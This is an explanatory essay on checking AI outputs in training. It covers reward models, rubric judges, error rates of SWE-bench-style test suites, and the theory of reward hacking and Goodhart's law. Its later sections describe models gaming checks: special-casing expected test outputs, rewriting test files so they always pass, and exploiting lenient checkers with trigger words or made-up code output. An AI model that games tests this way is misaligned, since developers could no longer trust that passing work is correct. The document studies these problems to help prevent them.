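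When a question has many correct answers, an answer key can't list them all, but automatic checking may still be possible. Countless programs compute the median, and one test accepts all the correct ones because it compares the values they return, not their text. Prose has no equivalent of running a program, so a checker has to understand two paragraphs to decide whether they give the same explanation of the moon's phases.

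Even in mathematics, a rule-based checker can be less accurate than a language model. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) studied problems whose answers, such as equations, sets and matrices, can be written in many equivalent forms. They collected 168 cases in which a widely used rule-based checker and the language model o3 disagreed about whether an answer matched the reference. o3 agreed with human labels in 94.05% of them. Because the sample contains only disagreements, this figure doesn't give the rule-based checker's overall error rate.

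One remedy is to restrict the form of the answer. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025), which tests whether models can spot inconsistencies in scientific papers, uses multiple choice, which a script can mark the same way every time. When models answered freely instead, three model judges disagreed on the scores and rankings of the same answers. But offering options changes the task. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from a set of mathematics and engineering questions, o3's score fell from 69.10 to 62.90, and the score of Qwen3-235B, a model from Alibaba, fell from 69.33 to 55.58. Some drop is to be expected, because producing an answer is harder than picking one. But in one example the researchers examined closely, Qwen had worked backwards from the options, and it made false assumptions without them.

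### Readers who want different things

When someone asks whether to leave a steady job to open a bakery, two readers may agree on what the question means and on every fact about the bakery trade, but still prefer different answers because one cares more about security and the other about independence. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected many people's ratings of alternative answers to the same open-ended questions. For some pairs of answers, people's choices were spread almost evenly over all the options, so an average would represent very few of their views.

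The person asking can supply some of the missing information, such as their savings or how much detail they want, but they may not know the rest until they have read an answer and disliked it.

Two papers that bear on whether ambiguity is the main obstacle list it as one of several causes of these disagreements. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) built a classification of causes from 100 randomly chosen disagreements in each of two preference datasets. Some requests were underspecified, so both answers addressed a valid interpretation. Other causes included different tastes in style and format, and disagreement over when and how a model should refuse. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists ambiguity, the design of the rating task and differences between raters among its causes. It adds that these causes interact, since people from different groups may read an ambiguous text in systematically different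 ways.

Such classifications separate the causes but don't establish which is the largest. The examples are better evidence against the claim. The sentence about the library has one reading but is hard to check. The request for a median function has several readings for a list of even length, but a test suite can check the answer because the suite's author picked one. So a task can be ambiguous or hard to check without being both. Ambiguity is also often the easiest of the four obstacles to remove, because a clarifying question may be enough. For factual answers the larger problem is usually access to the world, and for advice and creative writing it is what readers value.

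### Checkable language and uncheckable code

If these obstacles belonged to language as such, code would be free of them and language would always have them. Neither is the case.

| | A fixed procedure can check it | It takes judgement, or nobody can check it fully |
|---|---|---|
| **Code** | median([7, 1, 5]) returns 5; the program finishes within 10 seconds | The interface is pleasant to use; the structure is easy to maintain; the program resists attacks that nobody has thought of yet |
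| **Natural language** | The final number is 42; the answer has at most 200 words; the quotation appears in the source | The explanation is clear to a beginner; the advice is wise; the quoted passage supports the claim |

Python can check a word limit in one line, `len(answer.split()) <= 200`. This counts "well-known" as one word and a dash with spaces around it as another, so even this rule involves disputable choices. A script can check a quotation almost as simply by searching the source for the exact string. It may wrongly reject a quotation because of a line break or a different style of quotation mark, but these errors can be fixed.

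An exact string search can confirm that a quoted passage appears in a source, but not that the passage supports the claim. *QUEST* (2026), a project that trains research agents to write reports with citations, uses a model to label each cited page as supporting the claim, not supporting it, or unknown. Two different models agreed on 91.8% of the labels for 500 pairs of claims and pages. This agreement is high, but two correct implementations of an exact string search would agree on all 500.

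The difficult code cases are hard to check for different reasons. An interface runs identically for everyone, but whether it is pleasant depends on who uses it. Maintainability concerns future changes that nobody has specified. A script can count the lines in each function, but that is only a proxy, since a program with short functions can still be a mess. For security, developers can test every attack they know, but the claim that no attack works covers all inputs, including any the designers didn't anticipate, such as the radar echoes from the moon at Thule. Checking a program can also require information about the world. If a program prints the library's opening hours, running it doesn't show whether those hours are correct.

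Formal answers can also be hard to check. In *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026) classify five fields by how people verify results: symbolic comparison for mathematics, matching the output for science questions, execution for code, judgement of meaning for healthcare, and solver software for engineering design. They point out that parsers and solvers are fragile and take a lot of computing, which in effect makes even structured fields hard to verify at scale.

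Whether an answer can be checked therefore depends on both the task and its test oracle. The median exercise can be checked given the expected outputs, and a factual question can be checked once someone has stored a reliable answer. Because anyone can run code, it is fair to say that many programming tasks can be checked, but not everything people want from code can be.

### A taxonomy based on missing information

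Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, offers a formal version of the division. It treats a task as a probability distribution over a request X, a target output Y, and a context C that matters to the output but is absent from the request. The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain the output is, in bits, and the mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much of that uncertainty the request removes. The "reliability ceiling" is

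$$R^*=\frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)},\qquad 1-R^*=\delta_r+\delta_u$$

Here δ_r is the share of uncertainty that more context could resolve, and δ_u is the share that no context could resolve, because it depends on subjective factors with no fixed value.

Suppose there are eight equally likely outputs, so H(Y) is 3 bits, and the request narrows them to two. One bit of uncertainty is left, so R* is 2/3. If the remaining choice is between two conventions for the median, the customer can settle it, so δ_r is 1/3 and δ_u is 0. If the choice is between two endings of a poem and nothing could make either one correct, δ_u is 1/3.

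Majumdar calls a task fully verifiable if both δ_r and δ_u are zero, as in arithmetic, formal proofs and code with complete specifications. A task is ideally verifiable if only δ_r is above zero, as in factual questions, medical diagnosis and code with ambiguous specifications. Creative writing and open-ended advice are unverifiable because δ_u is above zero. For unverifiable tasks, Majumdar proves that no fixed checker that sees only the request and the answer can be right for every evaluator, because the set of acceptable answers differs between evaluators. The proof doesn't depend on a request having many acceptable answers, since a checker can accommodate those.

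Code reaches a ceiling of 1 only if programs that behave identically count as the same output, even when their text differs. Nobody can observe the ceiling directly. Even when a request fully determines the answer, computing it may be intractable.

The last caveat is important, even though it appears in an appendix. Whether a given program ever stops depends only on the program and its input, so the question is fully verifiable by this definition, although Turing proved that no general procedure can answer it for every program. The library's opening time is ideally verifiable because some further information would settle it, and the formula ignores how hard that information is to get. The taxonomy describes whether an answer is determined, but training also needs a way to find the answer quickly, thousands of times.

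To illustrate, Majumdar compares top scores on public benchmarks. On most writing benchmarks, the best models score close together and well below the maximum, while the mathematics benchmarks with similarly close scores are nearly solved. This fits the idea of a lower ceiling for writing, but scoring methods could produce a similar pattern, since the level at which judged scores stop rising may depend as much on the judge as on the task. For example, when *QUEST* removed a reference report that its model judge used for calibration, roughly half of the responses got scores close to 1.

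### What stands in for the missing check

Developers still need a number to train on, and there are several ways to get one without an executable check. A learned reward model gives each answer a score r. In the common Bradley–Terry form, training adjusts the scores so that the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A lead of 1 point predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 points about 88%. The score reflects only which answers people tended to choose, whatever their reasons.

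*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to judge creative writing. The judge reads two answers, states principles that suit the request, criticises both answers and then scores each from 0 to 10. The paper trains it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when it gives the higher score to the answer marked as preferred in the data. It then uses the judge to train a writer. For each request, the writer makes several attempts, and one is picked at random as the reference. Attempts that the judge scores above the reference earn +1, and the others earn −1. The paper describes this as turning subjective assessments into verifiable rewards. A program can check whether the judge's scores match the recorded preference, but that preference is still a matter of taste.

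A rubric breaks the judgement into smaller questions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual calculation. Each request has its own list of criteria with weights, positive for things the answer should do and negative for things it should avoid, and a model decides yes or no for each. For the explanation of the moon's phases, the rubric might give +3 for saying that the sun always lights half of the moon, +2 for using only words that a child knows, and −3 for blaming the earth's shadow. An answer that gets the sunlight right, uses a difficult word and avoids the mistake about the shadow earns

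$$R=\frac{3+0+3}{3+2+3}=0.75$$

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) labels each criterion as verifiable or "fuzzy". A program checks a criterion if it can extract the relevant content, such as a time or a list, and compare it with a known target. A model judge checks the fuzzy criteria, so one answer can fall on both sides of the table above.

Judging answers can be inexpensive. *Autorubric* (2026) reports training a small model on requests with an average of 7.44 expert-written criteria each. The judge cost about $12 over 50 training steps, or roughly a tenth of a cent per answer, with 32 requests per step and eight answers to each. So a judge can provide much of the speed and scale on Wei's list of what makes a task verifiable. *Autorubric* describes such rewards as interpretable but not deterministically verifiable.

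How often model judges agree depends heavily on what they are asked to assess. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four model judges assessed the same answers to legal questions. They agreed 99.9% of the time on answer behaviour (whether a response attempts an answer). On faithfulness they agreed 84.3% of the time, when chance alone would have produced 74.7%. Judges can agree and still be wrong, because four models can share a mistake, but low agreement means the reward depends on which judge the developer chose.

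### Training with a verifier and training with a reward model

Training on checkable tasks might also improve performance on uncheckable ones, which would make the missing check less important. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* by varying the source of the prompts and the type of reward separately. Each main run trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with the same algorithm on 5,000 prompts. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, web questions on many subjects, or open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from a verifier, which compared the final answer with a reference, or from a reward model, which scored the whole response without seeing a reference. For mathematics the verifier was a set of rules, and for the web questions it was a small language model.

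The figures in the table are percentages. MATH500 tests mathematics, and HumanEval tests programming. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a model judge prefers the trained model's open-ended answers to those of a comparison model. AlpacaEval 2 also corrects for answer length.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
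| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training with a verifier improved open-ended answers a lot, but the gains levelled off early. A model from an earlier project, trained with the same verifier on 46 times as many web questions, reached only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2. Replacing the verifier with the reward model raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 4.4 points when training on mathematics prompts and by 12.7 when training on web questions, so the type of reward mattered more when the prompts allowed answers to differ in more than the final result. No run combined chat prompts with a verifier, because chat prompts have no reference answers.

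In the other direction, training without a verifier hurt mathematics scores surprisingly little. The model trained only on chat scored within a point of the mathematics-trained model on MATH500. On the harder AIME competition problems, the mathematics-trained model, which had the verifier, kept a small lead of 14.3 to 11.7. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may have learned something about correctness.

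The gap in open-ended quality also appeared in a model with 8 billion parameters, which scored 63.6 on AlpacaEval 2 after chat training with the reward model and at most 35.6 after training with verifiers. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower scores to the three runs it assessed but still ranked chat training first, at 21.9 against 8.9 and 11.4. Yin and colleagues conclude that the advantage isn't an artifact of the judge. The evidence is convincing for these two judges, but both are language models and may share preferences with the reward model that human readers don't have, so it remains uncertain how large the advantage would be for people. The experiment also provides little direct evidence about training on code execution, because its verifiers only compared final answers and didn't run unit tests.

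## How often tests accept wrong code and reject right code

The verifiers in that experiment only compared final answers. Test suites, which check most code, also make errors, and researchers can measure these before any model exploits them. The table sorts 1,000 imaginary programs, 200 of which do what the task-setter wants. It assumes that every right program passes the tests and that 5% of the wrong ones also pass.

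| | The program meets the intent | The program doesn't meet the intent |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests pass** | Correct pass: 200 | False pass: 40 |
| **Tests fail** | False fail: 0 | Correct fail: 760 |

Five per cent sounds low, but 240 programs pass and 40 of them, about 17%, are wrong. On a much harder task, perhaps only 10 of the 1,000 programs are right. About 50 of the 990 wrong ones still pass, so about 83% of the passing programs are wrong. In general, if a share c of the programs is right, a share α of the wrong ones passes and a share β of the right ones fails, then

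$$\text{share of passing programs that are wrong}=\frac{\alpha(1-c)}{\alpha(1-c)+(1-\beta)c}$$

In training, the same test suite can be reliable on easy tasks but unreliable on hard ones, where most of the reward may go to wrong programs.

Researchers use "false positive rate" both for α and for the share of passing programs that are wrong. Most audits measure the second, because it is easier to collect passing programs and look for mistakes in them. That share depends on the model and the number of attempts as well as on the tests.

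### AlphaCode and EvalPlus

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which describes a DeepMind system for programming contests, reports an early measurement of how often tests accept wrong code. For each of several datasets, the researchers picked 50 problems that a small model had solved and checked one passing solution to each by hand. On the raw contest problems, which had an average of 12.4 tests each, 62% of these solutions were wrong. The rate was 60% on APPS and 30% on HumanEval, two other popular datasets. The model had up to a million attempts at each contest problem, which gave wrong programs many chances to pass the tests.

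The researchers then made new tests by changing existing inputs, for example by adding 1 to a number or swapping two characters. They kept a new input only if 30 known correct solutions all gave the same output, and they dropped problems that still had too few tests. The average number of tests per problem rose to 203.7, and the share of accepted solutions that were wrong fell to 4%, or two out of 50. Another 42% gave right answers but were too slow.

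*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) added tests to HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks. One task asks for the items that two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT's function sorted the items and then converted the result to a set, which in Python doesn't preserve order. The function passed the original tests because they used small numbers such as 2, 3 and 4, which happened to come out in order anyway. It failed a new test with 6, 8 and 1.

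The EvalPlus tool raised the average number of tests per HumanEval task from 9.6 to 764.1. Across 26 models, the largest drop in success rate was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT beat it with the added tests. Some of HumanEval's reference solutions were also wrong.

### Tests taken from pull requests

Adding test inputs works well for short functions, because a reference solution can supply the expected output for each input. Much coding-agent training now uses larger tasks from GitHub, a site where developers share code. A user reports a problem in an "issue". A developer then proposes a code change in a "pull request", often with new tests, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it.

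*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes how to turn a merged code change into a training task. An automated pipeline separates the change into a fix and a set of tests, restores the code to its earlier state, and builds a sandbox with a script that reports pass or fail. The pipeline keeps the task if the tests fail on the old code and pass with the developer's fix. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, works in much the same way. The agent gets the issue and the old code but not the tests. Its change, called a patch, must make certain failing tests pass without breaking others that passed before.

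This admission check shows that at least one fix can pass. Other correct fixes may still fail, because the developer wrote the tests to confirm one particular change. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool that analyses Python code. The issue is a request for type hints to appear in the tool's diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test has run. In another example, the tests cover three separate problems that a pull request fixed in a mathematics library, but the task describes only one of them.

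Sometimes the detail missing from the task description is arbitrary. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) discuss an issue in Django, a web framework, where a date field crashes when someone submits a very large year. The test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0". A fix that returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test. The Qwen Team found tests that required typos in the output, and instructions that relied on private Slack discussions.

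A model can pass a test that checks for details missing from the task description by guessing, by following the project's conventions, or from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning that Django had added it around version 4.1.

### Right fixes that fail

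In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove unfair tasks from SWE-bench. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that only 5–10% of those 500 tasks were flawed.

OpenAI's February 2026 audit covered the 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests enforced unstated implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description didn't mention. The 138 tasks are not a representative sample, because they were chosen for o3's failures. But even if the other 362 tasks in the benchmark have no flaws, about 16% of the benchmark is seriously flawed.

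OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, and then withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports two reviews of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and engineers in a separate review judged 34.1% broken. Both figures also include tasks whose tests were too weak.

Aggarwal and Hu tried to find overly strict tests without human reviewers. They flagged a task when two language models both classified its tests as rejecting some reasonable fix. On tasks with known answers, the method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of those with fair tests. It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro.

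They then had a model loosen the flagged tests in Verified and reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new behaviour, and 61% passed. Loosening a test also lets in wrong patches, so this is an upper bound on how many correct patches the original tests had rejected. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, provide the most direct evidence about training, because they audited SWE-Gym, which is a training collection rather than a benchmark. Two language models compared each requirement in the tests with the issue. If either model suspected that a requirement was unfair, coding agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed on that detail, then ran the tests on it. Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 55% had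 a test that rejected a fix the models considered reasonable. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspect requirements without seeing the verdicts, and in 33 cases both agreed that neither the issue nor the existing code settled the point.

Developers can easily mistake errors in tests for weaknesses in the model. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a project in which coding agents rebuild old software. The researchers found 28 defects in the project's checks, 24 of which rejected correct code. They had at first blamed the model for 27 of the 28.

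### Wrong fixes that pass

The share of passing patches that are wrong depends on how thoroughly auditors check them and what they count as wrong. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of the project's tests, and 7.8% of the passing patches from three coding tools failed. They then had a language model write tests to distinguish each patch from the developer's fix, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently. Different behaviour can still be acceptable, so they inspected a sample by hand and estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong. In one case, a geometry library was rejecting ordinary points as if they had imaginary coordinates. The patch turned off the check in that situation, so the library would also accept points that did have imaginary coordinates.

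*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) went further by having a model invent plausible wrong patches and write tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 passing patches (about 20%) from the top 30 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The leading entry's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it to fifth place. In one task, 25 patches passed a database password along without converting it to text, which fails if the password is a number. The issue is a request to change how Django passes the password, and the paper's summary of it doesn't mention numbers. So someone could call the new test unfair in the same way as the test for "0-0-0".

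Zhang and colleagues counted a patch as wrong only if two models classified it as wrong and a script showed that it broke something that had worked before. Even by this stricter standard, 26.1% of 1,854 different patches that passed the tests were wrong, and another 37.3% got no clear verdict.

At every level of difficulty, between 19% and 36% of the passing patches were wrong. The share wasn't clearly larger on hard tasks, although the arithmetic at the start of this section predicts that it should be much larger there. This means that wrong patches must pass far more often on easy tasks. The figures imply that fewer than about 5% of wrong patches pass on tasks where the model passes once in eight attempts, and more than half pass where it passes seven times. This estimate is rough because many verdicts were unclear, but α evidently depends on the kind of mistake the model makes as well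 as on the test suite.

METR (2026) used the broader standard of whether a project's maintainers would accept the patch. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. This figure is adjusted for inconsistent reviewing, since the maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of human patches that the projects had merged.

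Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and others were badly written. A working but badly written patch counts as a false pass only if the task-setter wanted more than working code, as a maintainer does and someone who needs a quick repair may not. METR also points out that the agents, unlike human contributors, couldn't revise their work after feedback.

The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests and found a valid fix for only one of 27 issues. This does not necessarily contradict the audits of strict tests. The sample is so small that the true rate could be nearly a fifth, and it covers only three of the benchmark's twelve projects. The other audits also covered any reasonable fix that the tests would reject, while the maintainers reviewed only patches written by models.

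The company Datacurve estimated both error rates for SWE-bench Pro in May 2026. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve ran ten model configurations on 30 random tasks and had a language model judge the patches. The tests accepted 8.5% of the wrong patches and rejected 24% of the right ones. The figures for DeepSWE were 0.3% and 1.1%, but DeepSWE is Datacurve's own benchmark. Tests also make mistakes on tasks other than bug fixes. *Veritas* (2026) audited 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, another benchmark for agents, and confirmed that the official tests for six of them accepted a defective result.

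### Filtering the tasks before training

Developers can try to remove unfair tasks, and the Qwen Team built a judge for this. The judge is a language model that explores a task's code, runs commands and reads the tests, then decides whether the instructions are clear enough and whether the tests match them. The team compared several versions with human labels. Precision is the share of the judge's positive labels that the humans agreed with, and recall is the share of the humans' positive labels that the judge found. When given examples and the developer's fix, the judge reached 100% precision and 83% recall on clarity, but 76% precision and 87% recall on whether the tests matched, so roughly a quarter of its positive labels for matching tests were wrong. Matching is harder to judge because the judge has to work out from the code what the tests cover.

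Poor tasks were much more common among those a Qwen model never solved than among those it often solved. A model trained on the filtered tasks did better on SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench than one trained without the filter, and about the same on SWE-bench Verified.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in a sample of SWE-Gym tasks. Of the tasks that their starting model never solved, 74% were unfair, meaning that their tests rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Simply dropping every task that the model never solves would help little, because GRPO learns nothing when all attempts at a task get the same reward. Unfair tasks that the model never solved supplied only 0.9% of the groups of attempts it could learn from, while unfair tasks that it sometimes solved supplied 19.5% and would remain in the training set.

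One of these tasks is to add a warning when somebody uses an outdated feature of pandas, a data-analysis library. The issue doesn't give the wording, but the test requires the developer's exact text. All eight attempts in one group added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the developer's sentence passed. Four of the others failed only because of their wording. The update therefore favours recalling or guessing a sentence over fixing the problem.

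Auditing the training tasks had a modest but visible effect on results. Zhang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model three times on 512 original tasks and three times on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty. The scores are the average percentage of tasks solved. Neither benchmark shared any projects with the training tasks.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro |
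|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original, without never-solved tasks | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 |

Averaged over both benchmarks, every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on original tasks. But three runs is a small sample, and on each benchmark separately, the best run on original tasks beat the worst run on audited ones. It is still reasonable to conclude that the errors matter and that training can make some progress despite them.

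### Errors that a model can learn to cause

Whether tests are reliable enough to serve as rewards depends on more than how often they are wrong. Suppose that the errors were pure chance, so that every wrong program passed with probability α and every right one failed with probability β. A right program would then earn 1 − β on average and a wrong one α. The difference is

$$J=(1-\beta)-\alpha$$

With Datacurve's figures for SWE-bench Pro, J is 1 − 0.24 − 0.085, or about 0.68. As long as J is above zero, right programs get more reward on average than wrong ones, so training still pushes the model toward right programs, though more slowly.

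Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random marking errors with systematic ones, which depend on what the model writes. They trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task that a computer can mark perfectly, and deliberately added errors to the marking. Moderate random errors delayed learning without much effect on the final result. A rule that rejected right answers in a certain format had the same effect, because the models soon stopped using that format.

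Systematic false passes could do lasting damage to accuracy. When the checker accepted any answer close to the right one, the models learned to give close answers. By about training step 50, nearly all their wrong answers passed, which left almost nothing to learn from, and accuracy stopped improving. In another version, the checker accepted any response that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models opened with it, still did mostly correct arithmetic, and levelled off below normal accuracy. When it was "python", they wrote imitation code and made up its output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

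The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes, and a collapse could follow even when very few wrong answers passed at first. Egashira and colleagues also tested a systematic pattern of false passes that the models had essentially no way to exploit, and it only delayed learning.

Real test suites are closer to the systematic case. Unless a test is flaky, the same program gets the same verdict every time, so it matters whether the model can learn which wrong programs pass. A median function that fails only on very large numbers will pass most suites, but a model gets no extra reward for making that mistake. A program that looks up the expected answers in a table also passes, and a model that has seen the tests can learn to write one.

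In the runs by Zhang and colleagues, the model never saw the tests and showed little sign of such learning. They wrote extra tests for 143 of the audited tasks, and these rejected about 19% of the passing patches on those tasks, a share that did not trend upward during training. Adding the extra tests to the reward barely changed what the model wrote. But each run lasted only 80 steps, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400.

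## How training turns a gap in the tests into a habit of cheating

The error rates in the previous section may change with longer training, because each one was measured on the wrong programs that a particular model happened to write. Suppose that 1% of a model's wrong programs simply return the expected outputs for known test inputs, a trick called special-casing, and that these always pass. The other 99% contain ordinary mistakes, and 4% of those pass, so about 5% of all the wrong programs pass. If training then raises the special-cased share to 90%, about 90% of the wrong programs will pass the same tests.

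An audit of ordinary outputs shows how often a model hits a gap in the tests by accident, but not how often it will use that gap once training rewards it for doing so.

### When a better score can mean a worse result

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of a proxy reward that is open to hacking. They compare policies. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, which for a language model means the probability of each next token given the text so far. Let J_true(π) be the average true reward of a policy π, and J_proxy(π) its average proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

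$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')>J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)\qquad\text{and}\qquad J_{\text{true}}(\pi')<J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

A single false pass makes a test suite hackable in this sense. A model that solves a task half the time and otherwise fails scores 0.5 both on the tests and on what the task-setter wanted. A model that solves it 40% of the time and produces the false pass another 20% scores 0.6 on the tests but 0.4 on what the task-setter wanted.

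Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy reward is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. Rewarding the attic and the bedroom is safe if each plan fixes which rooms the robot cleans, since a plan with a higher score never cleans fewer rooms in total. It isn't safe if the robot can decide at random whether to clean a room. Cleaning the attic 90% of the time and nothing else scores 0.9 on the proxy and is worth 0.9 to the owner. Cleaning the attic 80% of the time and the kitchen every time scores only 0.8 on the proxy but is worth 1.8 to the owner.

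Their main theorem generalises this. It assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that every state is reachable, and that the reward depends only on the current state and action. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning at least one policy and every policy close enough to it. On such a set, if the true reward does not give all policies the same value, a proxy is unhackable only if it gives them all the same value or ranks them in exactly the same order as the true reward.

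A policy's value is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. Policies with equal true value therefore lie on a flat surface, as do policies with equal proxy value. If the two surfaces aren't parallel, some small change to the policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, and an open set of policies always has room for that change.

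The theorem is narrower than it sounds. Skalse and colleagues also prove that for any finite set of policies, some proxy differs from the true reward without being hackable. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small missing condition, that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line.) A neural network can produce only a small fraction of all possible policies, so it isn't clear that the theorem strictly applies to language models. The definition of hackability also includes harmless cases, such as a robot that could have solved climate change but learned to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. The theorem covers learned reward models as well as test suites, so it can't explain why hacking would be more common in code.

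*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues that is closer to what developers worry about. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. For code training, the natural reference policy is the model before training.

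### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens.

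In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, selecting for a high score also selects for luck, as when a program passes its tests by chance. Suppose the score is the true value plus random noise, and both follow independent normal distributions around zero with the same spread. Then something with a score of M has an expected true value of M/2. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. This effect is unavoidable with an inexact measure, but it is fairly mild because a higher score still predicts a better result.

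The extremal form of Goodhart's law appears when selection reaches cases unlike those in which people observed the relationship between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low in winds beyond their design limits. Similarly, passing the tests may not be good evidence of correctness among programs that a long training run has selected for passing, even if it is good evidence among ordinary attempts.

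Causal Goodhart covers interventions that break the link between a measure and its goal. For example, a teacher who changes students' grades can raise the measure without teaching them anything. Rewriting a test file so that it always passes is the same kind of intervention.

The adversarial form involves another agent with its own goals. In a story that may be legend, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. It is debatable whether a language model in training has goals in this sense, but the other three forms don't require any.

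The damage from optimizing a flawed measure depends partly on how far the measure can stray from the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which pushing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong law, under which it harms the goal. They prove that the strong law is favoured when the gap between measure and goal has a long tail, meaning that very large gaps aren't too rare. A pass-or-fail reward limits the gap on any one program, because a false pass gets the same reward as a correct solution. Training can therefore favour cheating over honest work only if cheating passes more often.

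### A model with two strategies

Suppose an honest attempt passes with probability a and a cheating attempt with probability b, and let x be the share of attempts that cheat. The average reward is then xb + (1 − x)a. If training makes each strategy grow in proportion to its advantage over the average, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x\,\big(b-xb-(1-x)a\big)=x(1-x)(b-a)$$

This is the replicator equation from evolutionary biology. It becomes simpler in terms of the log-odds of cheating, ln(x/(1 − x)), which are 0 at a share of one half and about −4.6 at a share of 1%:

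$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{x}{1-x}=b-a,\qquad t_{1/2}=\frac{\ln\big((1-x_0)/x_0\big)}{b-a}$$

Here x₀ is the share of attempts that cheat at the start, and t₁/₂ is the time until half of them do. The unit of time depends on the size of the training updates. If x₀ is 1%, b = 0.9, and the tasks are hard enough that a = 0.2, cheating reaches one half after ln(99)/0.7, or about 6.6 units. The table assumes that honest passes are real solutions and that cheating never solves the task.

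| Time | Attempts that cheat | Attempts that pass | Attempts that solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 21% | 20% |
| 3 | 8% | 25% | 18% |
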